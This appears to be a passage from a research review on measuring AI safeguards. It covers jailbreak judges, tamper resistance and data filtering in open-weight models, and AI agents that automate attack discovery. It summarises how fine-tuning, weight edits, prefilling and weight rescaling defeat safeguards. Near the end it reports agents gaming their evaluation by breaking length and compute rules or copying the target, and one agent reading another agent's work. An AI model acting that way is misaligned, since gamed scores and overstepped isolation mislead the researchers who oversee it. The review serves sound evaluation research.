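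Deeb and Roger had no control model for facts learned in pretraining. Their recovery rate can't show whether the test taught the model those facts, because the baseline is the original model, which already knew them. A substitute that would take little compute is to retrain the model on some events that happened after its training data ends, then test it on others.

Later results from Xiao and colleagues nearly supply the missing control. In their tests, this kind of retraining raised the scores of RMU models by 23 to 31 points, but raised the scores of models unlearned with their best combination of methods by only 4 to 6. If the retraining had taught the held-out answers, it should have taught them to both groups. The second group kept most of their general ability, which makes it less likely that they gained less because they had become harder to train in general. Newly taught answers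 therefore probably explain at most a few points of the recovery that Deeb and Roger reported.

Their test uses only multiple-choice questions, although the recommendation is to use several formats. A high recovery rate therefore shows that the knowledge was still in the model, but not that the model could explain it.

### Jailbreaks that only look successful

Counts of successful jailbreaks contain false positives for a different reason. Researchers have no agreed definition of success. Rando and colleagues note that early studies just searched replies for certain phrases. Language-model judges have largely replaced this method, but Rando and colleagues call the newer approach circular because it leaves the vague task of defining harm to a second model. Many of these judges are also open to attack, and they count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless.

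Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests each and scored the replies in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counts a reply as a success if it contains no listed refusal phrase. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences. The third is a language model that follows the instructions of StrongREJECT, a published scoring method that also considers how specific and convincing the reply is.

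| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked best of the eight attacks by the first two methods and worst by the third. Nguyen and colleagues read one model's 50 final replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor harmful information. The classifier was stricter than the language-model judge on some attacks and more lenient on others. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone does not show which of them is wrong.

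More attempts make a false positive more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, an attacker who collects 100 harmless replies to a request has a 63% chance of at least one false success. Nguyen and colleagues sent each request to Llama 2 a hundred times without any attack. The success rate was 100% by keyword matching and 50% by the language-model judge, up from 0% for both when they sent each request once. Some of these successes may be real, since a model that refuses once may comply later, but the replies also included incoherent and unrelated text.

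*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four published judges with more than 6,000 human labels and finds them only slightly better than chance on average. This result overstates the problem for ordinary use, because people labeled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the easy refusals. But the flagged replies are what matter when counting successful attacks. In one comparison, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterward. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. Even the human labels measured willingness to comply, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful.

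Judges also miss real successes. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that StrongREJECT found only 26% of real jailbreaks, and that only 29% of the replies flagged by another judge, JailbreakRadar, were real jailbreaks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that false positives inflate the attack success rate. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes a test that avoids false positives even if it misses some real jailbreaks. That is the right priority for refuting a claim that no jailbreak works, since one real success is enough, but a developer deciding whether to release a model should worry more about missed jailbreaks.

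Rando and colleagues add that companies often update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat an attack on the same system.

An attack is therefore easy to verify only if the testers defined success beforehand and a control rules out other causes. Attacks on image classifiers meet both conditions, because the correct label is known and the classifier labels the unaltered photograph correctly. Many prompt injections also meet them, because a program can check whether the agent sent the email, and a run without the injection shows whether it would have sent it anyway. Jailbreak testers could get closer to this standard by listing in advance the facts a harmful answer must contain, having an expert check the replies, and sending the plain request as many times as the attack.

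## Open-weight models: tamper resistance compared with filtered training data

Researchers test unlearned models by retraining them, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter replies, watch for suspicious accounts and fix a weakness when it learns of one. These measures stop working once other people have copies of the weights, and the company can't recall the copies, so any remaining safeguard has to be in the weights.

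A claim of tamper resistance covers many more attacks than a claim about prompts. The attacker chooses the training text, the learning rate, the optimizer and the number of steps, and can also edit weights without any training. No safeguard can withstand every such attack, because someone with enough money could train a new model from scratch. The claim therefore needs a stated budget for the attacker. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of limited claim to the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

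### Training against simulated fine-tuning

The best-known attempt to meet such a standard is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built on the idea behind adversarial training for image classifiers. In place of an attacker who changes pixels, TAR simulates one who fine-tunes the model. It minimizes

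$$
\lambda_1\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_2\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)
$$

where θ is the weights, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, L_TR is low when the attacked model is still ignorant, and L_retain is low when the model still works well on harmless text.

Training starts from a model that has already had ordinary unlearning. At each of 750 steps, the program runs 64-step fine-tuning attacks on the model and computes how the weights at the end of each attack would have to change for the attack to fail. It then applies that change to the weights from before the attack, because computing the exact gradient through the whole attack may not be feasible.

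The choice of L_TR mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximized the attacker's prediction error, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps, but the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by training the attacked model to spread its probability evenly over possible next words.

They tested TAR on Llama 3 8B against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP questions before the attacks and average accuracy after them. For comparison, it also includes RMU, the unlearning method that ten unrelated examples had undone.

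| Subject | No defense | RMU | TAR | General accuracy, no defense and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

TAR's averages stay close to the 25% that guessing would give, but the model lost about 11 points of general accuracy. According to Qi and colleagues, the TAR paper originally claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while the revised version claims "hundreds of steps".

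### The same attacks with different random seeds

Qi, Carlini and colleagues tested TAR under its designers' own threat model. Using the designers' code and published model, they ran three of the original fine-tuning attacks five times each with different random seeds. The designers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised biology accuracy to about 45%. Those results were within the range of the five runs, but the most successful run of each attack reached more than 60% accuracy, close to that of the undefended model.

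The original numbers were therefore sound measurements, but of the wrong quantity, because an attacker can repeat a failed run and keep the best result. If one run in five works, an attacker who makes ten independent runs has an 89% chance of at least one success.

The attack succeeded more consistently with a widely used training library than with the designers' own code, and more consistently still when training began with smaller steps. Qi and colleagues traced this to the extremely large gradients that TAR produces in the first few steps. The resulting jump in the weights seems to wreck the model before it can learn anything. If the attacker keeps those early steps small, the error falls smoothly. This closely resembles the masked gradients in image-classifier defenses, because TAR made ordinary training unstable but left the knowledge in place.

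Training on the retain set, which should not have contained the hazardous material, also restored most of the biology accuracy. RepNoise, the other defense in the study, largely failed after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. For TAR's first published model, even the score before any attack was unreliable. It was at chance in the standard question format but above 45% when Qi and colleagues used the model's normal chat format and read the answers it wrote out. The second published model did not have this problem but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

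Qi and colleagues also object to averaging over attacks. In the original biology tests, 20 of the 28 attacks used the same method on the same dataset with different settings. Two used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, and both got past TAR. If 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two restore it to 70%, the average is 28%, which looks like a success even though an attacker could use one of the two that worked.

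### Twenty-one models and a search over settings

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tests depend less on the tester's choices. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five published versions of Llama 3 8B with added defenses. Some attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful or harmless data, and one altered its internal activations without changing its weights. For every pair of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings.

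The researchers scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT and kept the most harmful result among runs in which the model lost at most a tenth of its score on a general exam. This limit excludes models that comply with every request but have lost much of their knowledge. Without it, one model's exam accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

The most damaging attack on each of the 21 models scored above 0.74. TAR lowered this score from 0.88 for the undefended model to 0.76, but its exam accuracy before any tampering was about 18%, compared with 45% without the defense. When Hossain and colleagues trained seven defenses themselves on three base models, none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

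Some of these defenses were designed for weaker attackers and can help against them. With at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, a tuned version of the Booster defense cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. That could protect a user who fine-tunes a model on a slightly contaminated dataset, but it could not stop someone who wants to remove the safeguard.

### Attacks that need no training

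TAR's threat model covers only fine-tuning and explicitly excludes jailbreaks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) asks whether an attacker needs to fine-tune at all. It tests two attacks that were already well known against TAR and SEAM, a defense that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. Both defenses were tested in versions meant to preserve refusals. One attack edits the weights to remove an internal direction associated with refusal. The other writes an agreeable opening for the model's reply and has the model continue from there.

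The paper reports that these attacks raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and benchmark. The weight edit caused most of the increase for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Benchmark of harmful requests | No added defense | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

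The result is convincing for SEAM but less so for TAR. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 96 edited versions of the model gave a reply that a judge model classified as harmful. That many tries leave room for false positives. When they used only the single edit that had worked best on other prompts, SEAM still failed on 58% of BeaverTails requests, while TAR failed on 6%, about the same as with no attack. The paper also gives conflicting figures for TAR's full-search result on HarmBench, 33% and, in a second table, 77%.

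These attacks do not refute a claim limited to fine-tuning, but they show that such a claim is little help to someone deciding whether to publish weights, because an attacker will try the easy methods first. Kuo and colleagues added the weight edit to the training of both defenses, which lowered the success rates of their attacks by only 10% to 20%.

### A model that never read the documents

Tamper-resistant training starts with a model that has dangerous knowledge and tries to prevent users from accessing it. Another approach is to leave that knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with all the data and some with filtered data.

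O'Brien and colleagues' filter uses a list of terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. It flags any training document that contains at least two of the terms. The strict version removes every flagged document, which took out 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the data for a final stage. A milder version uses a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage and removes only those the classifier also flags, which reduces removals in that stage to 4.96% of documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

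They then fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 documents for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models still knew much less than the unfiltered one, and they resisted the fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, one of the safeguards added after training. This is what one would expect if the knowledge had never been in the filtered models' weights.

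O'Brien and colleagues took care over the questions too. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They varied their attacks less, making four fine-tuning runs per model, two of them with LoRA, all at the same learning rate. Given what Qi and colleagues found with new seeds and a gentler start to training, this is a small sample of what an attacker might try. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case, and that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" for someone already equipped to run 100.

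Filtering also has limits that appear without any retraining. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and a supplied text together. Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for tendencies. Models trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to turn toxic, perhaps because a model doesn't need rare documents to learn to be rude. TamperBench measured willingness to comply and included no filtered models, so its results neither support nor contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues.

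### Missing knowledge and slow learning

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) retested the published *Deep Ignorance* models with an attack that changes how a model learns without changing what it does. A language model computes how much attention to give each earlier word by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Doubling all the queries and halving all the keys leaves every product the same, so the model gives the same answers but responds differently to training.

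A version with single numbers shows why. Let the product be s = qk, and let L′ be the slope of the attacker's loss with respect to s. One gradient step of size η moves q by −ηkL′ and k by −ηqL′, so s changes by about

$$
\Delta s \;\approx\; -\eta\, L'\,(q^2 + k^2)
$$

If the attacker first multiplies q by α and divides k by α, the bracket becomes α²q² + k²/α². With q = k = 1 and α = 8, the bracket rises from 2 to about 64, so the same step moves the product about 32 times as far. In a real network, rescaling can speed up learning, or slow it down if it makes the steps badly balanced.

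Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the models on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, with three random seeds.

| Model | Accuracy on the attacker's questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

They conclude that the filtered models' resistance is simply an artifact of how the weights are scaled, which is somewhat more than the results support. Rescaling closed the gap on the questions the attacker trained on, but on held-out questions it only narrowed the gap from about 15 points to 6, measured with only three seeds. The comparison also speeds up training only for the filtered model, while a fair estimate of what filtering adds would use the best attack on each model. And the experiment covers only 293 steps,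 compared with 10,000 in the original test. It does establish that rescaling the weights before training starts, which requires no extra training, can remove much of a measured advantage.

Deeb and Roger define removal as zero mutual information between the weights and the answer. Rosati and colleagues construct a model whose outputs contain no information about the answers, but which learns them in one gradient step on the attacker's data. The model has useful internal features that its last layer multiplies by zero, and that one step can reconnect them. Perfect removal therefore doesn't guarantee that relearning will be slow.

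Several groups are now trying to make relearning slow as well. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also, at intervals during pretraining, trained the model to predict such text badly. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi ran the attacks themselves. Rescaling would be an obvious next test.

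Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, define the goal as a model that resists every attack in a stated class, which is another "for all" claim. Their method pushes selected neurons into a range where their gradients nearly vanish. It resisted fine-tuning better than existing unlearning methods in their tests, but vanishing gradients also made many image defenses look strong before they were broken.

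A third method moves hazardous knowledge into separate parts of the network and cuts them out before release. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied it to models made of many "experts", subnetworks of which only a few handle each word. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, WMDP biology accuracy rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with this method and from 44.1% to 78.3% with the best competing one. But in the procedure they describe, the removed experts are reattached during this fine-tuning and cut out again afterward. A developer can do that, but an attacker who retrains the public version has no reason to, so the result provides little evidence about tamper resistance.

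### Exact retraining and distillation

Filtering excludes data before training. When somebody asks for data to be deleted later, the equivalent is retraining from scratch without it. SISA reduces the computation this takes by dividing the data into separate parts, training one model on each and combining their answers, so a deletion requires retraining only one model. Even that may take too much computation for a large language model.

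Distillation is a compromise between unlearning and training on filtered data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) starts with a model that has suppressed some knowledge and trains a new network, with random initial weights, to imitate its outputs. Knowledge that remains in the old weights but never affects the outputs cannot pass to the new network. The experiments tested removing knowledge of a language and of arithmetic operations, and used models trained on filtered data as the standard to match. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes the result as matching models trained only on harmless data. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that the models had at most 500 million parameters and faced at most 500 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. The new network also trained for as many steps as the original, so distillation saves more work in sorting data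 than in computation.

### Why the weights cannot prove what the data was

With all three methods, the developer asks others to trust the model because of how it was made. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, asked whether anyone could confirm such a history from the finished weights, and concluded that nobody can. Each training step uses a small batch of b examples and changes the weights w by the average of their gradients:

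$$
w_{t+1} \;=\; w_t \;-\; \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla L(w_t, x_i)
$$

Each training step depends only on the average gradient of the examples in a batch. In one dimension, two examples with gradients of 1 and 3 have the same effect as two with gradients of 2. A developer who trained on a person's record can therefore look for a batch without it that would have produced almost the same step. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and show that it works on standard models and datasets. The same weights can then count as the result of training with the record or without it.

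A full training log doesn't solve the problem. An auditor who repeats each logged step has to tolerate small differences in the results, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. A forged batch can produce a result within that tolerance. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure, by showing under outside scrutiny that a particular algorithm ran correctly. They suggest verifiable computation, which produces a proof that a program ran as stated.

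*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also calls definitions based on retraining "generally not auditable" and proposes a statistical test of the model's outputs instead. The test is practical, but because it examines only outputs, a model can still pass if it retains knowledge that its outputs don't reveal.

Forged logs matter more for privacy than for dangerous knowledge. A person who wants a record deleted cares whether the developer used it, and a forged log misrepresents that. Even an accurate log doesn't show what the model can do, which is the concern for someone worried about weapons.

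### What an auditor can and cannot check

An auditor who watches the whole training run can check whether the developer excluded a given list of documents by searching the data for each one. The answer will not change when somebody invents a better attack. In this respect, evidence about the training process avoids the asymmetry between verifying attacks and verifying safety claims.

The claim that the filter missed nothing hazardous is harder to verify, because one overlooked document refutes it. But the training data is finite, unlike the set of possible attacks, and an auditor can sample it at random, so the rule of three applies without the usual objections. If experts read 3,000 random documents from a filtered dataset of 300 million and find nothing hazardous, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. That still allows 300,000 hazardous documents, over twelve times as many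 as O'Brien and colleagues used for their attack. To lower the limit to 1,000 documents, the experts would have to read about 900,000. They would also need to agree on what counts as hazardous, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents.

Sampling the filtered training data doesn't show what a model might infer from it. A model that has read ordinary biology textbooks may be able to work out some of what the filter removed, and a stronger model could work out more. According to the same paper, early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed absent from their training data. The only way to look for such abilities is to test the finished model, and as with failed attacks, a test that finds nothing doesn't prove there is nothing to find.

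If a fact is missing and the model can't infer it, the attacker has to supply it. No better optimizer or rescaling can get around this, so it is a firmer limit than one inferred from any number of failed fine-tuning runs. But it doesn't guarantee that an attack will be slow or expensive. O'Brien and colleagues hope that good data will be the bottleneck, and mention that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. They add that nobody yet understands well how the effort of collecting such data relates to what a model learns from it. An attacker who already has the right documents may not need to train the model, since the filtered models could use text placed in the prompt.

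## AI agents that search for attacks

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen image defenses in 2020, and their main message was that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". No single strategy had worked on all thirteen, and each attack had needed careful tuning. Carlini and Tramèr, who both worked on that study, have since helped measure how far this is still true. By 2026, AI agents were writing attack algorithms that did better on average than any of the published ones they started from, mostly by recombining and tuning those methods.

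### A search program and a coding assistant

The first attempt at automation came within a year and used no language model. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) sorted the parts of published adaptive attacks into three groups: basic attacks and their settings, quantities an attack can optimize, and changes that make a copy of the defended network easier to attack, such as deleting a layer. For each new defense, their program searches for a good combination of these parts. It tries many attacks on a few images and tests only the best ones for longer. Any attack it finds must still fool the original defense.

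Yao and colleagues tested the program on 24 defenses. On ten of them it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, the fixed suite of four attacks, and on the rest it did about as well or slightly better. They had deliberately kept outdated attacks in the collection, and against one defense a weak attack worked because the detector did not flag it. But the program can only combine pieces people have already supplied. They left creating new pieces to human experts because they thought finding truly new attacks was too creative to automate fully.

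Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, had GPT-4 write all the code for an attack on AI-Guardian, a defense from that year's IEEE S&P conference. The defense covers part of each image with a secret pattern and shuffles the class labels in a secret order, so it protects a classifier only while attackers don't know these secrets. Carlini recovered them from the public part of the system and from its responses to queries. The attack reduced robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%, and AI-Guardian's designers accepted that it works.

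All the ideas were Carlini's. The published transcript contains several false starts, which he blames on his own bad suggestions. GPT-4 turned those suggestions into code anyway. It made mistakes in the complicated parts of the algorithms, repeated them after he corrected them, and never asked what he meant. Carlini was sure he would have finished sooner by writing the attack himself. He also picked a defense he expected to be easy to break. Its designers reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even when they could change each pixel by 2.0, which is twice the full range of pixel values and enough to replace the whole picture.

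### Seventy-five defenses and four steps

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent could carry out a whole attack on its own. The agent gets a defense's code, a limit on how much it may change each pixel, and 1,000 images. It must return altered images that the defense misclassifies. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

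The benchmark includes 51 implementations of real defenses. To find them, the researchers filtered 612,495 papers down to 211 suitable ones with public code, but could run the code for only 46. Another 24 defenses come from a self-study course and are short, readable rewrites of known defenses.

Existing general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that follows the same four steps as a human expert. It first gets the defense to run as a function that takes an image and returns a probability for each class. It then makes this function produce gradients, takes a single step along the gradient to check that the direction is useful, and extends this to a multi-step attack. The table shows the number of the 51 real defenses on which the agent completed each step.

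| Step completed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Defense runs correctly | 15 | 31 |
| Defense produces gradients | 12 | 22 |
| Single-step attack works | 8 | 13 |
| Multi-step attack works | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but only 6 of the 51 real defenses. (One figure caption gives 9, but the text and the results table give 6.) The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the real defenses but fewer of the exercises (13 of 24).

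Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40 failures came at the first step, before it had anything to attack. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for TensorFlow 1, an old version of a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. These failures reflect trouble with old research code more than an inability to design attacks. Claude's other 20 failures came mostly from missing or misleading gradients, a problem researchers had published remedies for in 2018. In one case the agent replaced the gradient of an awkward component with the sum of the image's pixels, which gives an attack no useful direction. Giving the agents a paper that described a successful attack on the defense did not help much.

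Carlini and colleagues added newer models in the July 2025 conference version. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses, and a combination of several agents broke 37%. On the exercises, Opus 4 scored 79%, barely more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a benchmark made only of exercises would have shown little of the progress. These mid-2025 results give only a lower bound on what 2026 agents could do against the same defenses.

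A successful attack on the benchmark does not always refute the published defense, because the researchers may have used a simplified version of it or poor settings. They acknowledge this and warn against treating the results as conclusive evidence against any particular method.

### An agent that rewrites the attack algorithm

The agents in that benchmark attacked one defense at a time. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues asked agents for something more general, a better algorithm for attacking language models. The algorithms in question need white-box access. Each one searches for a short string of tokens that makes the model write a chosen output when the attacker adds it to a prompt. The score is the loss

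$$
L(x) \;=\; -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p\big(t_i \mid \text{prompt},\, x,\, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}\big)
$$

where x is the added string, t₁ to t_T are the tokens of the chosen output, and p is the probability that the model gives to each one. A loss of zero means that the model is certain to write the output.

Panfilov and colleagues ran the agents in an autoresearch loop, named after a program that Andrej Karpathy published in March 2026. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, starts with the code and results of 33 algorithms published between 2019 and 2026. It reads them, writes a new algorithm, runs it on a computing cluster, checks the loss and repeats the process. Each new algorithm is added to the collection, so the agent can build on it later. The agent works without guidance, though the researchers can step in if it gets stuck or starts to cheat.

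To keep the comparison fair, every algorithm gets the same amount of computation per attack and the same string length. Otherwise, the agent could win by searching longer. The researchers also base the final ranking on targets the agent never saw, so an algorithm that only suits the training targets has no advantage.

The target of the first experiment was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that checks whether a message breaks a safety policy. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack succeeds if the model labels the request safe. The best earlier algorithm succeeded on 19 of the 40 requests (48%). Two independent runs of the agent produced algorithms that succeeded on 30 (75%) and 32 (80%).

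The 80% is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the version from each run that did best on those same 40 requests. With so few requests, the best of many versions will have scored well partly by luck. Luck could account for several points, but hardly for a 32-point lead.

In the second experiment, the agent developed algorithms for making three small models write random sequences of ten tokens. The researchers then ran these algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model the agent had never seen, which was trained to resist prompt injection. On 50 held-out tasks, the agent's best algorithm made the model print the attacker's word every time, compared with 82% of the time for the best earlier algorithm. Nasr and colleagues had already broken this model with a different kind of search. The new result was that an algorithm developed on other models, for a meaningless task, could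 break it without any adaptation.

The attacks on both models work directly on token IDs, and some of the strings would turn into different tokens if an attacker typed them as text. The success rates therefore hold for someone who can feed tokens to the model, including anyone with the weights, but may be lower for someone who can only send text.

### How good the old methods were

The agent's lead over earlier algorithms depends on how well those algorithms did, and the abstract of *Claudini*'s first version gives much lower figures for them than the revised version does.

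| Target | First version, earlier methods and agent | Revised version, earlier methods and agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | at most 10%, 40% | 48%, 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 56%, 100% | 82%, 100% |

An appendix of the revised version still gives 40% for the algorithm that the main results list at 75%. On Meta-SecAlign, the agent's lead shrank from 44 points to 18. A measured success rate is only a lower bound on what an attack can do, whether the attack is old or new, so comparing a new attack with carelessly run old ones will overstate the progress.

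For the random-token task, Panfilov and colleagues addressed this by tuning the 25 best earlier algorithms with Optuna, a standard program that searches for good settings. Each algorithm got 100 trials. The agent had about 100 trials in total and beat the best of these 2,500 results on its sixth trial. Optuna's later improvements helped only on the training targets, while the agent's carried over to new ones.

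The agent's algorithms were not better everywhere. The next table gives the average loss (lower is better) on held-out random targets for version 82, which also reached 100% on Meta-SecAlign.

| Model attacked | Best earlier method on that model | Agent's version 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 7B | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 1.41 |
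| Average of the best single method | 2.51 | 1.85 |

Version 82 clearly beat the best earlier algorithm on two models, narrowly beat it on one, and lost to it on two, including Llama 2 7B, which the agent had used during development. This comparison slightly disadvantages version 82, because the best earlier algorithm may differ from model to model. On average, version 82 beat each earlier algorithm. But a tester who wants to know how weak a particular model is should still run several algorithms, including old ones.

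### Old ideas in new combinations

Panfilov and colleagues found that most of the agents' new versions only changed the settings of an earlier version, and most of the larger changes merged two or more published algorithms. The few ideas that looked new were mainly ways to escape when the search got stuck, such as replacing some tokens at random after a period without progress. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, a model from another company, independently combined the same two published algorithms, differing only in the settings.

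The agents did much worse without the library of earlier algorithms. When the researchers gave them only GCG, the standard algorithm of this family, and internet access, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best training loss of 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had all 33 algorithms. GPT-5.5 reached 6.03, compared with 1.06. Claude found one of the missing algorithms online, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG.

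The 2020 view that no fixed attack is enough for every defense still looks right, since even the agent's best algorithm lost to older ones on two of five models. The view also held that people have to adapt the attacks, but this no longer holds when the attacker has a numerical score and a good library. In the run against the safeguard model, the agent tried variations of known techniques until one suited the target, as Tramèr and colleagues had done by hand.

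It is less clear whether agents can find an attack that needs a new idea. Panfilov and colleagues consider their results a lower bound, and suspect that the loop limited the agents. An agent could only run a complete attack and read the result, whereas a person would stop halfway, look at what went wrong and test a hunch. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it.

### Why attacks suit this kind of search

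An autoresearch loop needs a score that a program can compute, and attacks on models often provide one. Carlini and colleagues call attacking image defenses "mechanistically verifiable" because only the defense's accuracy on the altered images counts. It doesn't matter how the attacker made the images or whether anyone understands why they work.

Agents also get feedback quickly. In Claudini, a run with GPT-5.5 took about 19 minutes per experiment, so 100 experiments would take about 32 hours. The agents ran on ordinary subscriptions costing $20 to $200, though each run also used five data-center graphics cards.

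An agent can also be wrong most of the time and still find a working attack. If 99 of its 100 algorithms are useless, a sceptic can still confirm that the other one works by running it again, without trusting the agent or reading its reasoning. Many of the versions in Claudini were far worse than the ones they started from.

### Gaming the score

An agent can also exploit a numerical score. In the first run against the safeguard model, Claude stopped finding real improvements after about 95 versions and began to game the evaluation. It made the string longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random starting points, and got around the compute limit by starting each attack from the best string of the previous one. The training loss fell from about 1.2 to 0.03, but the later versions did not work well on the held-out requests, which exposed the gaming.

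Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a different way around the task. The string had room for 15 tokens and the target had only 10, so its algorithm copied the target into the string before starting the search. This algorithm reached a loss of 0.04 on held-out targets, compared with 0.26 for Claude's best algorithm. Testing on held-out targets could not expose the shortcut because it works equally well for any target of that length. The researchers noticed it by looking at what the agent had done, told the agent not to use it, and left it out of the main comparison. On Meta-SecAlign, the shortcut version did worse than the best tuned earlier algorithm.

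Testing on new targets can catch an algorithm that fits the old ones too closely, but not a flaw that all the targets share. To find such a flaw, the testers need to use a different kind of task or read the code.

The two cases would also count differently in a test of a defense. Copying the target was within the rules, and any input that makes a defense fail while staying within the threat model is a real break, however the agent found it. Copying was a problem here because the researchers wanted a better search algorithm. A string longer than allowed is outside the threat model, like the image attack that exceeded its pixel limit because of a bug, and a separate program can check the string's length.

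In another incident, the agents were not properly isolated from each other. A GPT-5.5 agent noticed that a Claude agent was using the same graphics cards, read the other agent's solutions and began to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. Otherwise, they would have credited GPT-5.5 with Claude's ideas.

### Loops that depend on a judge

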